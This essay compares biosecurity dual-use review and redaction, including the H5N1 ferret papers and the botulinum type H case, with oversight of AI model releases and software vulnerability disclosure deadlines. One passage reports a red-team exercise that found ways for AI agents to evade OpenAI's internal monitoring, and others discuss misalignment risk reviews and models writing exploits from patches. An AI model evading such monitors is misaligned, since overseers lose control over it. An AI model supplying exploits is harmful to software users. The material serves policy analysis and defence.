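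Four projects in about eight years is a small number. NIH told the auditors that it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the dual-use list, but that figure covers a different category, and most of those projects had no reason to go to the committee. Before a referral, a screening committee at NIH's infectious disease institute could also offer researchers the choice of removing the risky part, and the count of four excludes anyone who did. An outsider would need to know how many researchers took that option to judge the committee.

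GAO's main complaint was that HHS agencies reported the risks of their dual-use projects, and what they had done about them, to the White House but not to the public. In 2023, GAO asked HHS to say more about who sat on its department-level reviews and how they applied the criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. The 2026 policy partly addresses the complaint by requiring the new review body to name its members and report publicly on its recommendations every year.

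### Three complaints about the reviewers

As Harris described, nearly everyone in the old system had a reason to favor approval. Researchers need to publish to advance their careers. Members of a university committee may go easy on a colleague who could one day review them. Editors see restrictions as an attack on scientific openness, and an agency may be reluctant to limit work it chose to fund. NSABB got its money and staff from NIH, which sponsors much of the research in question.

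A 2016 decision shows how review can go wrong. NIH had to decide whether a funding pause covered coronavirus experiments by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the agency decided it did not, relying largely on EcoHealth's assurances and the institute's reputation. Some committee members wrongly assumed the experiments would not make the viruses more infectious. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group with a strong view on this research, but its account draws on the committee's emails.

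The U.S. Government describes the new review body as independent and "public-facing", and its members must have no conflicts of interest. That should prevent a repeat of 2016, when a funder alone decided whether its own grantee needed further review. But the members will be more independent of the laboratories than of the government, because the agencies that fund the research also set up the body, government officials sit on it, and the funding agency still makes the decision.

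A board of scientists may approve too much, but the new members may have the opposite bias. They include experts in law enforcement and national security, who could be blamed for an outbreak but are unlikely to be blamed if a vaccine is never developed. The best remedy is probably to include both groups and publish enough of the board's reasoning for outsiders to notice a pattern of bias.

Congress could create a stronger board. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent federal review among the options for lawmakers. Two bills introduced in March 2025 would have let an independent board approve or refuse funding, a power the 2026 body lacks.

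The complaint about limited expertise applies to scientists as well as editors. British researchers ran seminars with about 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008, and Harris reported that very few had thought about how someone might misuse their work. Even specialists struggle with the rules. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analysed a two-day workshop on the 2024 policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. One participant said that people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". Another asked whether a risk mitigation plan meant changing the organism, restricting what the researchers published, or not doing the research at all.

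The participants most wanted worked examples, meaning real cases with an explanation of what had worried the government about each. The 2026 policy answers the question about risk plans but gives no worked examples. It does introduce annual training and put a broad range of experts on the national body. GAO's audit found the HHS agencies' own risk reviews consistent with federal biosafety guidance, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researcher still makes the first judgement. If the researcher doesn't recognise the danger, and neither the university nor the agency catches the mistake, the national experts will see the proposal only through a random audit.

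Earlier US policies also applied only to federally funded research. Workshop participants feared that risky experiments would move to places with weaker oversight, at home or abroad. The 2026 policy partly closes this gap. An institution that takes federal money must check all its life-science research and, once a year, report any privately funded work in either risky tier. An institution that takes no federal money is "strongly encouraged" to do something equivalent, and risks its eligibility for future funding if it doesn't. A private company that never intends to apply for a grant can ignore these rules, and only a new law could change that.

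This last weakness matters most for AI. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a reviewer whose power comes from grants would have almost no influence over them.

### Who reviews an AI model

AI companies do not need a US regulator's approval to release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, but as of 4 December none was law. The power to stop a release therefore lies mostly with the company planning it.

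AI companies have set up internal checks on model releases. In 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. The company also now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

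The conflicts Harris lists apply more strongly to these people than to biologists. A university committee member might want to keep a colleague happy, but an AI executive may stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from the launch. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical is weak evidence that self-review can produce an unwelcome answer, because outsiders rarely see the cases in which a company considered a Critical rating and decided against it.

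Government testers are more independent of the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, under earlier names, they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They can tell a company that its safeguards are weak, but these agreements give them no veto.

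METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also has only an advisory role. Its October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describes a three-week test of how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, though nobody forced it to. This shows that a reviewer with good access but no veto can still change what a company does if the finding is specific and the fix is affordable.

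METR's other review, published two days earlier, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, which will stop being true as they improve, and much less because of safeguards or training. METR also called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. GAO similarly complained that people who see only the published part of an HHS risk review can't tell how good the review is.

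Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against. The commitments are voluntary, and auditors have an obvious reason to keep the companies that hire them as clients. The auditors could have real influence if the standards let them publish critical opinions without the company's consent, but otherwise they will have less influence than METR.

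AI companies have the same two kinds of reviewer that biology had before 2026. Insiders can refuse approval but are reluctant to, and outsiders can only advise. Under the 2026 biology policy, potentially dangerous research stays suspended until the policy's review board exists, but an AI company without an auditor can still release its model.

### Ninety days for one exploit

Biology's review body and AI companies work at very different speeds:

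| Decision or task | Time |
|---|---|
| Biology review body, ordinary route | 90 days (target) |
| Biology review body, expedited route | 30 days |
| OpenAI's rating of Astra, from first warning to "Critical" | 25 days |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | 3 weeks |
| Astra's exploit for a hardened operating system | 12 hours |

A board could rule on a whole model at about the expedited speed. OpenAI took 25 days to settle Astra's rating, and an outside board with access to the same tests could have worked alongside it. The ordinary 90-day review would be harder to fit between releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a 90-day review of the first would still have been running when the second came out. METR's review had a milder version of this problem. Its verdict on the risk as of July appeared in October, after Anthropic had released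 a newer model.

Boards do better with decisions that outlast a single model. One is whether a company should train a specialist hacking model. Another is the design of an access scheme: which organisations qualify for OpenAI's Red tier, how the company checks them, and what a model may do for them. A board could spend 90 days on those rules and then let the company apply them to several models, with a quick check whenever a new model is much more capable. University biosafety committees already work somewhat like this. They approve a project and its safeguards, and researchers don't need separate approval for each experiment.

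A review board could not review exploits individually in time. GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 Linux exploits in a single OpenAI test, while NSABB received six items in more than a decade. Hiring more reviewers would not solve this, because a defender who asks whether a flaw is exploitable needs the answer before attackers have it. A customer who had to wait 30 days, let alone 90, would use another model.

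The random audit is the part of the biology system worth borrowing here, because it happens after the decision and so delays nobody. Outside auditors could sample the security requests that a company's filters had allowed and judge whether the model should have answered them. The sample could be much smaller than 25%. If auditors checked 3,000 requests drawn at random and found no harmful ones, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. That could still mean as many as 10,000 harmful answers among ten million requests, so the auditors should also look harder at the riskiest accounts. They would need access to customers' conversations, which many security firms would dislike because the conversations may describe unfixed flaws.

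## Removing details from publications

A board that thinks a paper is dangerous can recommend redaction, a middle option between full publication and suppression in which the journal publishes the result without the details someone would need to reproduce it. NSABB recommended this for two papers on H5N1 bird flu in December 2011, but dropped the recommendation three months later, before either journal had published a redacted version.

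### Two ferret experiments

H5N1 mostly infects birds. About 60% of the people known to have caught it had died, but it very rarely passed from one person to another, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so easily. Two groups with US government funding studied this in ferrets, because flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some ways. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Each group made a virus that spread between ferrets through the air and linked the change to a small set of mutations. Fouchier worked with H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka put one H5N1 gene into a milder flu virus. Fouchier sent his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

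The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints NSABB's explanation of its advice. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing each paper's finding that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between mammals, but not the experimental method or the list of mutations. It thought governments needed to know about the risk, but that the withheld details could help "some person, organization, or government" make such a virus on purpose. The board called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

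The advice was not binding, but the government passed it on to the researchers and editors. It also promised to find a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. The plan depended on that promise, because a health agency that tests dead birds for dangerous changes in the virus needs the list of mutations to know what to look for.

### The missing way to share

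In February 2012, while flu researchers were observing a voluntary pause, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, editors from both journals and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of each paper.

They then tried to work out who would receive the withheld parts. Somebody would have to set the criteria, run the scheme, send the details safely to laboratories in many countries and make sure the recipients kept them secret. National laws on these matters differed. *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that the group agreed unanimously that nobody could set up such a scheme quickly.

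Some participants also argued that redaction would not hide much. Both groups had used standard methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

The argument that outside experts could work out the redacted details is a weaker objection to redaction than the lack of a scheme for sharing them. If outside experts could work them out, so could the experts at health agencies, and redaction would hinder those agencies less than its critics feared. It would still slow down anyone who lacked the skill, the animals or a high-security laboratory.

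The argument about fairness was stronger. The researchers had got their original virus samples through WHO's flu network. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member countries had agreed to provide such samples in return for a share of the benefits. A country that had supplied viruses might reasonably stop doing so if Americans decided which of the results it could read.

The group at the meeting favoured full publication after a delay to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety. Paul Keim, who chaired NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the studies, did not support this. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that a group with so many scientists, convened by an organisation with a virus-sharing agreement to protect, was likely to oppose restrictions. That is a fair criticism of the group's preference for publication, but a poor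 one of its finding that no sharing scheme was ready, because Keim and Fauci accepted that too.

### The second vote

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. By then Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers and clarified some of their results. The board also saw unpublished data on the virus in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

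The majority of the 18 voters thought Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that the paper would help someone misuse the work in the near future. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because he had started from a milder virus.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority cited new field data suggesting that knowing specific mutations could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve by a different route, in which case a well-known list of laboratory mutations could distract the people monitoring those viruses. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

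Another reason for the reversal was mostly practical. Casadevall, Enquist, Imperiale and colleagues (2013), some of whom had served on NSABB, wrote in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* that the board had learned redaction was not feasible, because export controls and other constraints meant the researchers had to publish all of their methods and results or none. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces the problem to the presidential directive of 1985, which allowed no option between open publication and classification.

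The 12 votes for publication are therefore weak evidence that 12 members had come to think redaction was a bad idea. They may have preferred full publication only because the alternative was no publication. Both sides still wanted a secure way to share sensitive results.

Fouchier needed a Dutch export licence before he could send his paper to Science. Both studies came out in full in May and June 2012, as CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* reports.

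### A toxin without its sequence

A journal did try redaction the following year. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found an apparently new botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and this would have been the first new type in more than 40 years. The team called it type H and reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it. In October 2013 the Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers on the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence, which the journal normally required.

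The researchers who found a new botulinum toxin proposed withholding its genetic sequence. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* quotes David Hooper, an editor at the journal that published their work, as saying that the sequence "wouldn't be withheld forever". Branswell reported in Scientific American that the journal planned to add it once someone had developed an antitoxin. Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision and knew of no earlier redaction in the life sciences for security reasons. They also asked who would count as a responsible scientist and how such a scientist would get the data.

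NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that federal officials had never advised Arnon to withhold the sequence, although his department had told reporters that they had. The officials wanted the live bacterial strain so that they could test the country's stockpiled treatments against it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014.

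Andreas Rummel, a toxin specialist in Hannover, also asked for the sequence without success. He said that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel pointed out that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin complained that without access to the strain or the data, nobody could judge whether the toxin was new.

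They were right to doubt it. In June 2015, CIDRAP reported that the standard licensed antitoxin had completely blocked the toxin in tests by CDC and University of Wisconsin researchers. The toxin's structure was a hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California team had used an older antitoxin that had lost some strength.

The sequence was already public by then. Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues had published the bacterium's genome in December 2014, in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*. Most of them worked at the Food and Drug Administration, and Rummel was a co-author. They knew from CDC's early results that an existing antitoxin worked, so they considered the sequence much less dangerous. Arnon's own team published a complete genome in 2021 (Dover, Barash and colleagues, *Closed Genome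 Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*).

The redaction lasted 14 months and ended for a sensible reason: scientists had found a working treatment. But the secrecy also made a mistake harder to correct. The case for withholding the sequence rested on the claim that no antitoxin worked, and other scientists needed the strain to test that claim. If CDC had received the strain in 2011, its researchers might well have settled the question before the papers appeared.

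Keim defended the redaction itself, which had warned the world without supplying a recipe, but he criticised the delay in sharing the strain. He thought the team could have given the sequence to other researchers under confidentiality agreements. He also suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date for its release.

One of the journal's reviewers had proposed the simpler course of waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. Fouchier also asked why the team was in a hurry. Waiting would have delayed the warning, but a doctor could do little with a warning about a toxin that no laboratory could test for. In this case, sharing the strain first and publishing later would probably have been better.

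### What editors agreed to do

A decade earlier, journal editors had accepted in principle that they might have to withhold material. In January 2003, editors from Nature, Science and other leading journals met scientists and officials in Washington. The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) commits the editors to publishing research in enough detail for others to reproduce it. It also states that an editor may sometimes decide that a paper would do more harm than good, in which case "the paper should be modified, or not be published".

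Those commitments conflict whenever the dangerous detail is needed to reproduce a result, as with the mutations and the toxin sequence. The group offered no rule for resolving the conflict. Its members said they could not yet define the dangerous information with lists, and left each journal to design its own review.

Journals have rarely used this power. By 2016, Harris knew of one rejection besides the smallpox paper, of a manuscript that modelled anthrax attacks from the air and inside buildings. The National Academy of Sciences' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* gives figures from the American Society for Microbiology, whose journals handle many papers on pathogens. Each year, only 0.04% of manuscripts submitted to nine of these journals mentioned an agent on the government's list, and 0% were rejected solely on dual-use grounds.

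Even official requests have had little effect. In 2005 a senior US health official asked the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences to hold back a paper modeling a botulinum toxin attack on the milk supply. The journal delayed the paper, met with officials, and then published it unchanged with a commentary. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists later disputes that also ended in publication, including one over the synthesis of horsepox virus.

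As with NSABB's six cases, the numbers may be small partly because some editors did not recognise the problem. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which one editor seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

### Papers that no journal has seen

An editor cannot redact a paper that is already online. Biologists now often post a manuscript on a preprint server such as bioRxiv before a journal reviews it. The server's staff screen submissions, but quickly and without assessing risk in depth.

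In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much sensitive material gets published. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, and found 2,361 matches. They had an AI model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent matches three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work extended the range of hosts a pathogen could infect. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

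The 23% figure overstates the share of bioRxiv papers that are dangerous, because the keyword search had already removed more than 95% of the papers. If the same rate held for all 2,361 that remained, the total would be about 550, or 1% of the original set.

Even that 1% is uncertain, because no human experts checked the scores on a large scale and the number of flagged papers depends heavily on the choice of model. The same 1,000 papers averaged 1.16 when GPT-4.1 scored them and 0.19 when a second model did. Titles and abstracts also leave out the methods, where a recipe would normally be. The study is better evidence that preprints can be screened automatically than that bioRxiv contains many recipes. A server that used such screening would have to keep the results private, since a public list of flagged papers would show attackers which papers to read.

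### How Anthropic reports flaws it cannot describe

AI companies publish most of their security findings themselves, so they can decide what to leave out without persuading an editor. Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and that more than 99% of all the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched.

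They described the fixed flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For unfixed flaws, they gave only the type of product and the general effect. For example, they reported that a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' work apart on a shared cloud server, let a malicious customer write into memory outside their own area. They also said that the model had failed to turn this flaw into a working exploit, but they didn't name the product.

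Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's programme for giving the model to defenders, gives mostly totals. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The company promised much more detail once patches were widely installed. It named one fixed flaw, in the cryptography library wolfSSL, and said an attacker could have used it to impersonate a bank's website. It would publish the full technical analysis later.

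Totals are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic helped by publishing the results of human reviews, mostly by six outside security firms, for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage of review | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had assessed | 1,752 |
| Reviewers found to be real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

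Reviewers thus confirmed the severity of 62% of the flaws they assessed. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two figures measure slightly different things and may come from different kinds of flaw, but anyone relying on the April figure would have expected a higher one in May. Anthropic gave no similar breakdown for the 10,000 flaws found with its partners.

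The outside firms do roughly what Keim wanted a neutral third party to do. They see the withheld details and report whether the claims are correct. They are less neutral than he had in mind, since Anthropic chose them.

### What a hash proves

Carlini and colleagues also published 15 cryptographic hashes. A hash function is a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. The version Anthropic used, from the SHA-3 standard, always produces 56 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make two files that give the same string.

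The researcher who found the flaw in the invented image library could use a hash like this:

1. On 8 March, the researcher puts the report and the exploit in a file, calculates its hash and posts the 56 characters publicly.
2. The maintainers release their patch on 2 April.
3. Once users have had time to install it, the researcher publishes the file.
4. Anyone can calculate the file's hash and compare it with the string posted in March.

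If the strings match, the researcher had that exact file on 8 March. The public post establishes the date, so it has to be somewhere the researcher cannot quietly edit. The file also needs to be hard to guess. If it contained only the name of the library, an attacker could hash the names of a few thousand libraries and look for a match. Writing a long report or adding some random characters avoids this problem.

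Hashes settle arguments about who found something first. They also stop a company from claiming, after reading about someone else's discovery, that its model had found the same flaw months earlier. In biology, a hash of the toxin sequence could have protected Arnon's claim to the discovery while he shared the data with other laboratories, but it would not have shown whether the antitoxin worked.

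Until Anthropic publishes the files, outsiders can check almost nothing about them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. Even after publication, a reader can test whether an exploit works on the old version of the software, but cannot tell from the hash whether the model wrote it without human help. The 15 files also cover only a tiny part of the thousands of flaws claimed.

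A company could post hundreds of hashes and later reveal only the impressive files behind them. Anthropic guarded against this by labelling each of its 15 hashes by type, such as a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and promising to publish every file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. But it did not list the dates of those reports, so an outsider cannot tell from the list when a particular file is overdue.

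### Prompts and code in academic papers

Academic researchers can avoid much of this secrecy by testing models on flaws that are already public, as both exploit-writing benchmarks from May 2026 do. The remaining sensitive parts are the exploits and the instructions given to the model.

In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an agent using GPT-4 had exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the agent's prompts, and the researchers offered to provide them on request. Withholding prompts was reasonable when good results depended on careful instructions, but it protects much less now. Carlini and colleagues say that their prompt for Mythos Preview essentially amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

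### When the user asks for the missing part

Redaction suits a company's own reports better than it suited the H5N1 papers. The company can send the withheld details to the software's maker without first needing an international access scheme. The details also need to stay secret only for a limited time, because they lose much of their value to attackers as users install the patch, although the patch itself can reveal the flaw.

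Removing details from a publication does nothing about what a model writes for its users. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of known Firefox flaws, and it produced 181 working exploits in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's defences. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it overnight to find a way to run code on a remote machine and had a complete exploit by morning. If Anthropic had redacted its report but released the model without safeguards, readers could have asked the model for the missing details. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted access to it.

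Capable models also reduce how much a company can safely say in public. NSABB was willing to publish the general conclusion about H5N1 because repeating the work took a laboratory, ferrets and expertise. In software, the general conclusion may be enough for someone else to find the flaw. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on the thousand runs that found the old OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other problems. Someone with a similar model who learns that a particular product has a serious unfixed flaw could pay for the same kind of search. It is therefore sensible to leave out the product's name. Even the type of product can be a useful clue if only a few companies make one.

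A company could train its model to redact its answers, for example by explaining a flaw and suggesting a fix but leaving out the working exploit. Many maintainers would lose little, but an attacker would have to get the exploit from another model. That could be an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, where nobody checks the user's identity.

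## What a patch does to the value of secrecy

A patch protects every machine that installs it, but as the image library showed, attackers can also use it to find the flaw, which remains on all the others. Once a patch is out, a good enough attacker can rebuild the exploit even if the company withholds it.

Rebuilding an exploit from a patch used to take specialists weeks, and defenders relied on that delay. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) lists some well-known cases. WannaCry, which locked up computers around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft issued the patch. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in equipment that companies use for remote access, took about two weeks. Of 25 N-days that the security company Mandiant examined in 2020, 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. A company that installed updates once a month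 would have patched in time more often than not.

In open-source software, attackers can often read a fix before any user can install it. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), a fix to Chrome typically takes weeks to get from the public code to the version that most people run, although the company moves serious fixes across sooner. Once downloaded, the update doesn't take effect until the user restarts the browser, which people put off. Phones have a further delay. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, pointed out that a chip company may fix its driver long before the phone makers that use the chip include the fix in their own updates.

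### Publication deadlines

Security researchers had rules for publishing flaws well before AI could find them. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000), a US government-funded centre that passes reports of flaws to software makers, announced that it would publish each flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed. It allowed exceptions, such as when attackers were already using the flaw. Government Technology reported at the time that the centre would not publish exploits, so this convention included a kind of redaction from the start.

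CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that people who find flaws often feel they have to go public themselves, sometimes with a working exploit, to make a company act. A predictable deadline puts pressure on the company without anyone having to do this. Such a deadline would be no use in biology, because there is no manufacturer to pressure.

Project Zero gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. From 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the patch if the maker had met the deadline. Critics worried that the details would still help opportunistic attackers, but Willis (2021) replied that the benefits to defenders outweighed the risk. In 2025 the team also began a trial of naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details, so that companies building on that product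 could prepare. Willis did not expect this to help attackers, which was a fair judgement in July 2025, before models could search a named product for flaws so easily.

In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic announced, three days apart, shorter deadlines for publishing software flaws. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, said that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with the wait falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Both organisations said their main reason was that someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw while it is still secret.

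Security organizations disagree about what to do once a patch is out. Project Zero has dropped its 30-day wait because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch very quickly. Silvanovich calls zero delay "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of what attackers do, and argues that the wait gave people a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has shortened its own wait from 45 days to 30 but kept it so that users have time to install the fix. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of the security company VulnCheck goes further than Project Zero's approach and treats any published patch as a public disclosure.

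The invented image library shows how much the rules differ. Its maintainers heard about the flaw on 8 March and released a patch on 2 April. Full details would come out on these dates:

| Rule | Details published |
|---|---|
| VulnCheck | From 2 April |
| Project Zero from 2028 | 7 April |
| CERT/CC | 22 April |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 2 May |
| Anthropic from 2027 | 2 May |
| Project Zero from February 2027 | 7 May |
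| Project Zero now | 6 June |

Project Zero's current rule withholds these details five weeks longer than the rule it replaced, because the maintainers released a patch quickly. For a company that took 89 days to release a patch, the old rule would have withheld the details until day 119, while the current rule withholds them until day 90. A maker can still ask Project Zero to publish sooner. The simpler rule also saves the team from negotiating over whether each fix is good enough, which matters when it finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

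CERT/CC thought that even 45 days could be hard for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline would not help. The software makers that Project Zero consulted also worried that they might fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones that had no deadline, or might decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages for these reasons, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets the company grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress.

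Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its own deadline. In November, it had still not published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. When attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic and VulnCheck both cut the deadline to seven days, since only the defenders still don't know about it.

### When publication helps the defender

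*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to decide whether publishing a dangerous finding helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge or heard it from each other anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. Defenders gain most if the problem is new to them, they can understand the finding, and it brings in more people to work on a solution. They also need a good solution to exist, and someone has to be able to get it to everyone at a bearable cost.

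A new virus and a browser bug come out of this very differently:

| Question | Dangerous virus | Browser bug |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Seldom, without a laboratory and years of training | Often, and more often with AI |
| Could they use what they read? | Only with a laboratory, skill and repeated experiments | Almost at once, if it includes an exploit |
| Would more people work on a defence? | Yes, at vaccine companies and health agencies | A few, but the browser's maker does most of the work |
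| Does a good defence exist? | Sometimes | Nearly always |
| How does it reach people? | One dose at a time | By automatic update |

The second and third rows favour publishing the virus. Few people could use a paper on it to do harm, and many researchers could use it to prepare. But if no vaccine is possible, their preparation may achieve little, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication usually safer for software flaws than for pathogens. They attributed the difference to how easily a problem can be fixed, rather than to computers as such. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing was normal in his own field, computer security.

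The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use its findings but not skilled enough to have discovered them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". AI shifts the zone toward less skilled people. A beginner with a capable model can turn a published flaw into an attack, while an expert with the same model might have found the flaw without the publication. If models keep improving, beginners will not need the publication either.

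They also reject an excuse that AI companies could easily make, that someone else will probably publish the same thing soon. If every research group reasoned that way, nobody would ever hold anything back, so a researcher should ask what rule would be best for the whole field. Attackers' ability to discover something for themselves does count in favour of publishing it. On this view, Project Zero and Anthropic can fairly cite attackers' growing ability to find flaws when they shorten their deadlines, but a company could not justify releasing an unrestricted hacking model on the grounds that a rival was about to release one.

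The framework covers only security, so a decision has to account separately for the general benefits of open science. It also dates from a time when patches had almost no downside. Shevlane and Dafoe note that defensive knowledge can sometimes help an attacker, and their example is a detection system that an attacker studies to evade it, but a patch is now a much better example.

### From patch to exploit in an hour

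In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly Claude models could turn patches into exploits. They started with 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model got the public code change, without Mozilla's own test for the flaw, along with a severity rating and copies of the software from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access, and Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models for the test.

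The models first had to make the old version crash without crashing the fixed one, which showed that they had found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for two. Mythos Preview produced its first crash after about 12 minutes and its thirteenth within 40.

The models then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file outside the area where JavaScript is supposed to stay. Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 exploited two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each.

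These patches appeared in Firefox's public code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. If the model had started work when Mozilla published the fix for the first vulnerability it exploited, it would have had an exploit about 18 days before anyone could install the update. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

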